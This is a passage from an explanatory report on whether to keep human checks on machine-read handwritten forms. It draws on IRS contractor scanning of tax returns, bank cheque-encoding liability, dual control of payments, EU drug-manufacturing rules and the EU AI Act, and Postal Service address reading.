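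This work is expensive. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, reported in *The IRS Has Made Limited Progress Achieving Paperless Processing* (2026) that paper returns made up only 6% of individual returns in the 2025 filing season but 72% of the processing costs. A paper return cost 43 times as much to process as an electronic one.

In 2021, the IRS began testing outside contractors, who scan returns, extract the data and send it on in the same format as an electronic return. TIGTA's *Progress Update on Tax Return Scanning Initiatives* (2023) describes how an IRS group compared the contractors' data with the scanned images. Each contractor could handle only a limited number of returns until its output had few enough errors.

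The IRS then spent nearly $61 million on a scanning system of its own, but had to stop work on it in April 2025, before it had scanned a single return. The agency went back to contractors under a programme called the Zero Paper Initiative. These are the results for the individual income tax return and two payroll tax forms that employers file:

| Period | Paper forms received | Forms scanned by contractors | Share |
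|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 to December 2024 | 53.3 million | 3.8 million | 7% |
| 2025 filing season, to May | 9.8 million | 517,000 | 5% |
| May to December 2025 | 11.9 million | 2.2 million | 18% |

The last row comes from TIGTA's *An Assessment of the IRS’s Implementation of the Zero Paper Initiative* (2026). The main obstacle was a shortage of people. The first contractor under the new programme estimated that it needed about 600 people to prepare and scan pages and review the results, but by August 2025 the IRS had cleared only 184 for this work. FedScoop's *House lawmakers renew IRS push to digitize paper returns* reports that the IRS shipped over 800,000 returns to the contractor in May 2025 and got 600,000 back for manual processing because the contractor couldn't handle them in time.

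Scanning therefore changes the human work more than it eliminates it. Some of the four current contractors' ten sites will be used only for staff to compare scanned returns with the extracted data and correct errors. After that, IRS employees still handle returns that break a rule or don't match the taxpayer's account. An IRS tool automates some of these corrections. By late February 2026, it had resolved 51% of about 212,000 returns, and the rest went to staff, according to TIGTA's *Interim Results of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026). One reason is that the tool can't access the whole return.

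It is also unclear whether the contractors save the IRS money. They charged about $3 per form until September 2025 and charge about $5 under the current contracts. The IRS estimates its own costs at $2.75 and $3.41 for the two payroll forms and $9.85 for the individual return. But those estimates include the cost of resolving errors later, which the IRS still has to pay when returns are scanned, and the contractors' bills don't separate the three forms.

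### The 2026 filing season

The IRS had planned to increase scanning gradually, but its own systems weren't ready for the 2026 season. According to *2026 Filing Season* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the system for keying individual returns couldn't process the new tax year's returns for the first six weeks. The in-house scanner for business returns couldn't process that year's returns at any point in the season. IRS officials blamed the loss of experienced staff who buy computer systems.

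The IRS sent 3.7 million business returns to contractors, up from 443,000 a year earlier. The contractors scanned nearly all of them, while IRS staff processed 860,000. Contractors also scanned 751,000 individual returns. About half of all paper returns went to contractors, according to GAO.

Individual returns were harder. At the start of the season, only one of the four contractors could read them, and by 28 February it had scanned 76,000 of the 201,000 it had received.

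Taxpayers waited longer than in 2025. An individual paper return took 30 days on average, up from 16, against a target of 13 working days. The quarterly payroll form took 72 days, up from 45, against a target of 32. These delays are weak evidence about scanning itself, because the processing unit also had 18% fewer staff. FedScoop's *IT cuts led to delays in IRS's processing of paper returns* reports that the IRS's chief executive had told senators in April that technology paved the way for the most successful filing season in history. GAO's figures give no reason to doubt that the season went smoothly for electronic returns, which made up 95% of the total.

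### Error rates for typed and scanned returns

IRS employees made transcription errors on about 22% of paper returns in 2021, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Getting Rid of the Kryptonite*. A moderately complex return has several hundred digits, so even a low error rate per digit affects many returns. If a return has 500 digits and errors are independent, employees got about one digit in 2,000 wrong.

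Few recognisers could match this without help. The basic network in the Bihar study read 99.1% of digits correctly. At that rate, only about one return in 90 would be error-free. Even at 99.87%, the best accuracy on the MNIST benchmark cited earlier, 48% of returns would contain an error. These estimates overstate the share of returns with errors, because misreads cluster and tax software had printed 50% to 60% of the paper returns, and print is easier to read than handwriting. But they show why contractors need people to review the output.

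The Taxpayer Advocate Service argues that software should still be more accurate than typing, because an employee has the same difficulty as the software in telling a 1 from a 7 and also sometimes hits the wrong key. This assumes that people and software misread equally often, but in NIST's 1992 test the best systems misread isolated digits about twice as often as a person did. Recognisers have improved a great deal since then, so the argument may now hold for clear digits in separate boxes, but it would have to be tested on real returns.

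Typing errors often lead to notices telling taxpayers about supposed arithmetic mistakes, according to a directive to the IRS from the head of the Taxpayer Advocate Service, published by Tax Notes. Taxpayers who disagree have to reply, and in 2021 the IRS took more than six months to process their letters.

The National Taxpayers Union's *Why Did the IRS Destroy 30 Million Paper Records Before Processing Them* cites a much higher figure, an official error rate of 43.6% for individual paper returns, against 4.5% for electronic ones, and attributes the difference largely to typing. Typing is unlikely to explain all of it, because the IRS's error system also catches mistakes by taxpayers and their advisers, as TIGTA's *Expansion of Self-Correction for Electronic Filers and Other Improvements* (2020) points out. Tax software prevents many of those mistakes before an electronic return is sent.

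People can still make typing errors when they enter data about a scanned document. The Washington Examiner's *IRS Audit Finds 1 in 4 Error Rate in Scanned Taxpayer Correspondence* describes a 2013 audit of letters that the IRS had scanned. The auditors found input errors in 24% of the cases they sampled, up from 18% in 2007.

There seems to be no public error rate for the returns that contractors scan. TIGTA's assessment of May 2026 doesn't give one and lists quality among the subjects of future reviews. The IRS must have some figures, because the contracts let it send more or less work to each contractor depending partly on accuracy. A House bill would require the IRS to use OCR on paper returns unless the Treasury secretary finds it slower or less reliable than typing, and that comparison would require an error rate for each method.

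### Who pays for a wrong cheque amount

A US bank has a direct financial reason to get the amount on a cheque right. The first bank to receive a cheque usually encodes the amount on it in machine-readable form. Later banks use the encoded amount and don't read the handwriting again.

Under Section 4-209 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted, anyone who encodes a cheque guarantees to the banks that handle it later that the encoded information is correct. If a business encodes its own cheques before depositing them, its bank gives the same guarantee. A bank that loses money because of a wrong amount can recover the loss, expenses and lost interest from the encoder without proving that the encoder was careless.

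In an example from the official comment on the section, a customer writes a cheque for $25,000 and the first bank encodes it as $2,500. The customer's own bank still owes the full $25,000. It can take this amount from the customer's account, so it loses money only if the account doesn't hold enough, and it can then claim the shortfall from the first bank. If the first bank instead encodes a $2,500 cheque as $25,000, the customer's bank can charge the account only $2,500. It has to recover the other $22,500 elsewhere, and the first bank is liable for any loss.

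The first bank therefore does most of the checking, which makes sense because it carries the risk and has the best evidence. A business that deposits cheques for $240, $1,250 and $85 writes a total of $1,575 on the deposit slip. If the recogniser reads the second cheque as $7,250, the recognised amounts add up to $7,575, and an operator looks for the extra $6,000. Someone who deposits a cheque by phone typically types the amount as well as photographing the cheque, which gives the bank a second reading without paying anyone for it.

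Liability also varies with the amount of the cheque, but the cost of keying does not. Under the cost rule for confidence thresholds, a bank should therefore have a person read a $50,000 cheque at a confidence score that would be high enough to accept a $50 cheque automatically.

The law doesn't require a person to look at any cheque. The Uniform Commercial Code's definition of ordinary care allows a bank that processes cheques automatically to leave them unexamined, provided that this follows the bank's own procedures and those procedures don't differ unreasonably from general banking practice. This rule matters most in disputes over forged signatures, and it doesn't cancel the guarantee of the encoded amount. A bank can therefore do without its operators if it is willing to pay for the errors they would have caught.

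### Two people for one payment

Banks often require two people to make an outgoing payment, regardless of the expected loss. Under this rule, called dual control, no employee can both enter a payment and release it. One types the account number and the amount, and a second, with a separate login, compares the entry with the instruction and releases the money.

The main purpose of dual control is to prevent fraud, because a dishonest employee would need an accomplice. It also catches typing errors, but probably less well than its reputation suggests. The second person usually sees what the first one typed, and in the student experiments, checking by eye left far more errors than typing twice. Some payment systems hide the amount and make the second person type it again, which turns the approval into double entry.

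A payment by Citibank in August 2020 shows how this kind of control can fail. The bank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it sent nearly $900 million of its own money. Three people had approved the payment. According to the federal court's ruling in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), they had to change three fields in the software to keep the loan principal in the bank, but all three approvers believed changing one was enough. Some lenders kept about $500 million until an appeals court sided with Citibank in 2022.

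No handwriting was involved, but double entry fails in the same way when both keyers read a European 1 as a 7.

A recogniser also changes what dual control achieves. If software reads a handwritten payment order and one employee releases the payment, no single employee has done both jobs, so dual control may still protect against fraud. But only one person has looked at the amount, and she saw the software's reading first. A bank that wants the old protection against misreads must have her type the amount from the order without seeing the software's reading.

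### The second check in drug manufacturing

Drug manufacturers in the European Union have to follow a rule that critical data entered manually should get an additional accuracy check. The rule is in the annex on computer systems (Annex 11) of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice. A second operator can do the check, or the company can use a validated electronic check, meaning one it has tested and documented as working.

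Suppose an operator weighs 12.50 kg of an ingredient, writes the weight on a paper record and later types 15.20 into the computer. A second operator who compares the two should notice the error, but a range check that accepts anything from 10 to 20 kg won't catch it. Annex 11 requires a second check but lets the manufacturer decide whether a person or software does it. In deciding, the manufacturer has to consider how critical the value is and what a wrong one could do.

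The wording also fits recognisers badly. The rule on additional checks covers manually entered data, so it applies when an operator types a field the software has rejected, but it doesn't literally apply when the software reads the field itself. A company that followed only this rule, and followed it literally, would give typed fields an additional check but leave the software's accepted readings unchecked. The annex's general requirement to validate computer systems should prevent this, but it doesn't set an error rate.

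The current text dates from 2011. In July 2025, the European Commission published a draft revision and took comments until October. Under the draft, systems should warn users about implausible manual entries, and data should preferably move between systems through tested connections rather than copying by hand. The 2011 text applies until a final version replaces it.

At the same time, the Commission published the draft of a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence. For critical tasks, the draft would allow only models that don't change during use and always give the same output for the same input. A network that reads single digits could therefore qualify. The draft states that generative models, which would include vision-language models (VLMs), shouldn't be used for critical tasks. Companies could use them for less critical tasks if qualified staff made sure that the output was suitable.

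Two other parts of the draft match good practice in form reading. A model that classifies data should have a confidence threshold where appropriate, and the manufacturer should consider marking very uncertain results as undecided. The model should also perform at least as well as the process it replaces. To show this, a manufacturer would need to know its own staff's error rate, which the IRS example suggests is harder to establish than expected.

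### Document readers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only of systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. The authorities, lenders and insurers that use these systems all receive handwritten forms.

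Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they don't materially influence a decision. A system can qualify if it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Act's introduction gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, which is a fair description of what a recogniser does.

A benefits office might use software to read the income on a handwritten claim. If the software only copies the number into a database and a caseworker decides the claim, the exemption probably applies. If the software also works out whether the applicant qualifies and recommends a refusal, it does much more than a narrow procedural task. The exemption also doesn't cover a system listed as high-risk that profiles people, for example by using their data to predict how reliable they are.

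The exemption is difficult to apply to a simple reader whose output nobody checks. An applicant could lose the benefit if the reader mistakes an income of 1,250 for 7,250, so the reading clearly influences the result. A supplier could answer that a typist's mistake could have the same effect, and that the Act's own example would make little sense if every possible error ruled out the exemption. That seems the better interpretation, but a court could disagree. A supplier who relies on the exemption has to document the reasons.

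Many form-reading systems don't need the exemption because their uses aren't on the list of high-risk uses. The list has no general entry for tax administration, and according to the Act's introduction, systems meant for administrative proceedings by tax authorities shouldn't count as law enforcement systems. The Act therefore probably wouldn't require human oversight at a European tax office that scanned its returns as the IRS does.

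Article 14 of the Act requires that people can understand a high-risk system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. Even for these systems, the Act doesn't require a person to check every field. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people by biometric data, such as their faces.

These duties also don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until then, data protection law may matter more. It already requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to human intervention in some important decisions that a computer makes alone.

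### Addresses that machines cannot read

The US Postal Service has cut human reading far more than the IRS has. A sorting machine photographs each envelope and tries to read the address. If it fails, it sends the image to a remote encoding centre, where a keyer types enough of the address for the software to find it in a database. The result goes back to the sorting plant, where a machine prints a barcode on the envelope.

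The Postal Service had 55 of these centres at the peak in the late 1990s and had closed all but two by 2013. By then, its software could read about 98% of handwritten addresses. Falling mail volume explains only a small part of the closures, since first-class mail fell by about a third over the same period and the number of centres fell by 96%.

The keyers see only addresses that the software has rejected. Nobody at the centres checks the accepted ones, so any misread among them goes straight to the sorting machine. The Postal Service can tolerate this for several reasons. The street, town and postcode have to match, so each serves as a check on the others. A letter carrier may notice that a name doesn't belong on the route, and someone who gets a neighbour's letter can hand it over or put it back in the post. An error usually delays a letter by a few days.

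A misread identity number on a tax return has none of these safeguards unless the agency builds them in. The Postal Service's experience therefore supports cutting human work where errors do little harm and someone later in the process is likely to notice them. It is weak evidence that an office could do the same with account numbers.

### The case for removing checks

Human checks are slow and expensive, and the delays also do harm. When the IRS defended its first scanning contract, it estimated that an interruption would cost taxpayers at least $173,000 a day, according to FedScoop's *National Taxpayer Advocate pins some IRS modernization blame on procurement hurdles*. Part of the cost of delay is interest on late refunds. A family that needs its refund for rent may suffer more from waiting two months for a correct figure than from a small error that the IRS fixes later.

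If staff put errors into 22% of paper returns, the fact that software misreads digits isn't enough reason for an institution to keep typing returns by hand. Reviewers can also introduce errors into values that the software read correctly.

Every person who handles a return can also see private information. FedScoop's *Watchdog flags security issues with IRS’s Zero Paper Initiative* reports that 14 employees at two contractor sites had access to taxpayer information without IRS authorisation. TIGTA counted 1,375 times they were in areas where the contractors stored or scanned returns.

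The most effective way to make a human check unnecessary is to avoid handwriting altogether. Tax software can print a barcode containing all the data on a return, and state tax agencies told the Taxpayer Advocate Service that these barcodes are nearly 100% accurate. Because 50% to 60% of paper returns come from tax software, the IRS could stop typing in more than half of them without relying on handwriting recognition. Seventeen states already used such barcodes in 2002.

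### The case for keeping them

An institution that saves money by removing a check often doesn't bear the losses from the resulting errors. If the IRS misreads an amount, the taxpayer has to answer a notice and wait for a reply. The agency pays interest on late refunds, but it doesn't compensate the taxpayer for lost time or a failed mortgage application. An office that counts only its own losses in the cost rule will therefore keep too few checks. Section 4-209 avoids much of this problem for cheques, because the bank that makes the error has to compensate the others.

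Removing a check also requires evidence that many institutions don't have. The IRS should know how many errors remain in the fields its contractors' software accepts before anyone stops comparing those fields with the scans. It can find out only by having people key a sample of them, so at least that much human work has to remain.

Typists put mistakes into 22% of returns, but that figure should be compared with the error rate of what contractors actually offer, which is software followed by people who compare its output with the image. If that combination turns out to be more accurate than typing, that will be a reason to use scanning, but not to dismiss the reviewers.

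Finally, a workforce is hard to rebuild. The IRS unit that processes returns had permission to hire 1,900 people for the 2026 season, but only about 800 had started by the end of February. Contractors also had trouble hiring, because applicants who needed a job at once couldn't wait four to five weeks for a background check. An office that lets its keyers go and then discovers a fault in its software may have to choose between a long backlog and data it knows is wrong.
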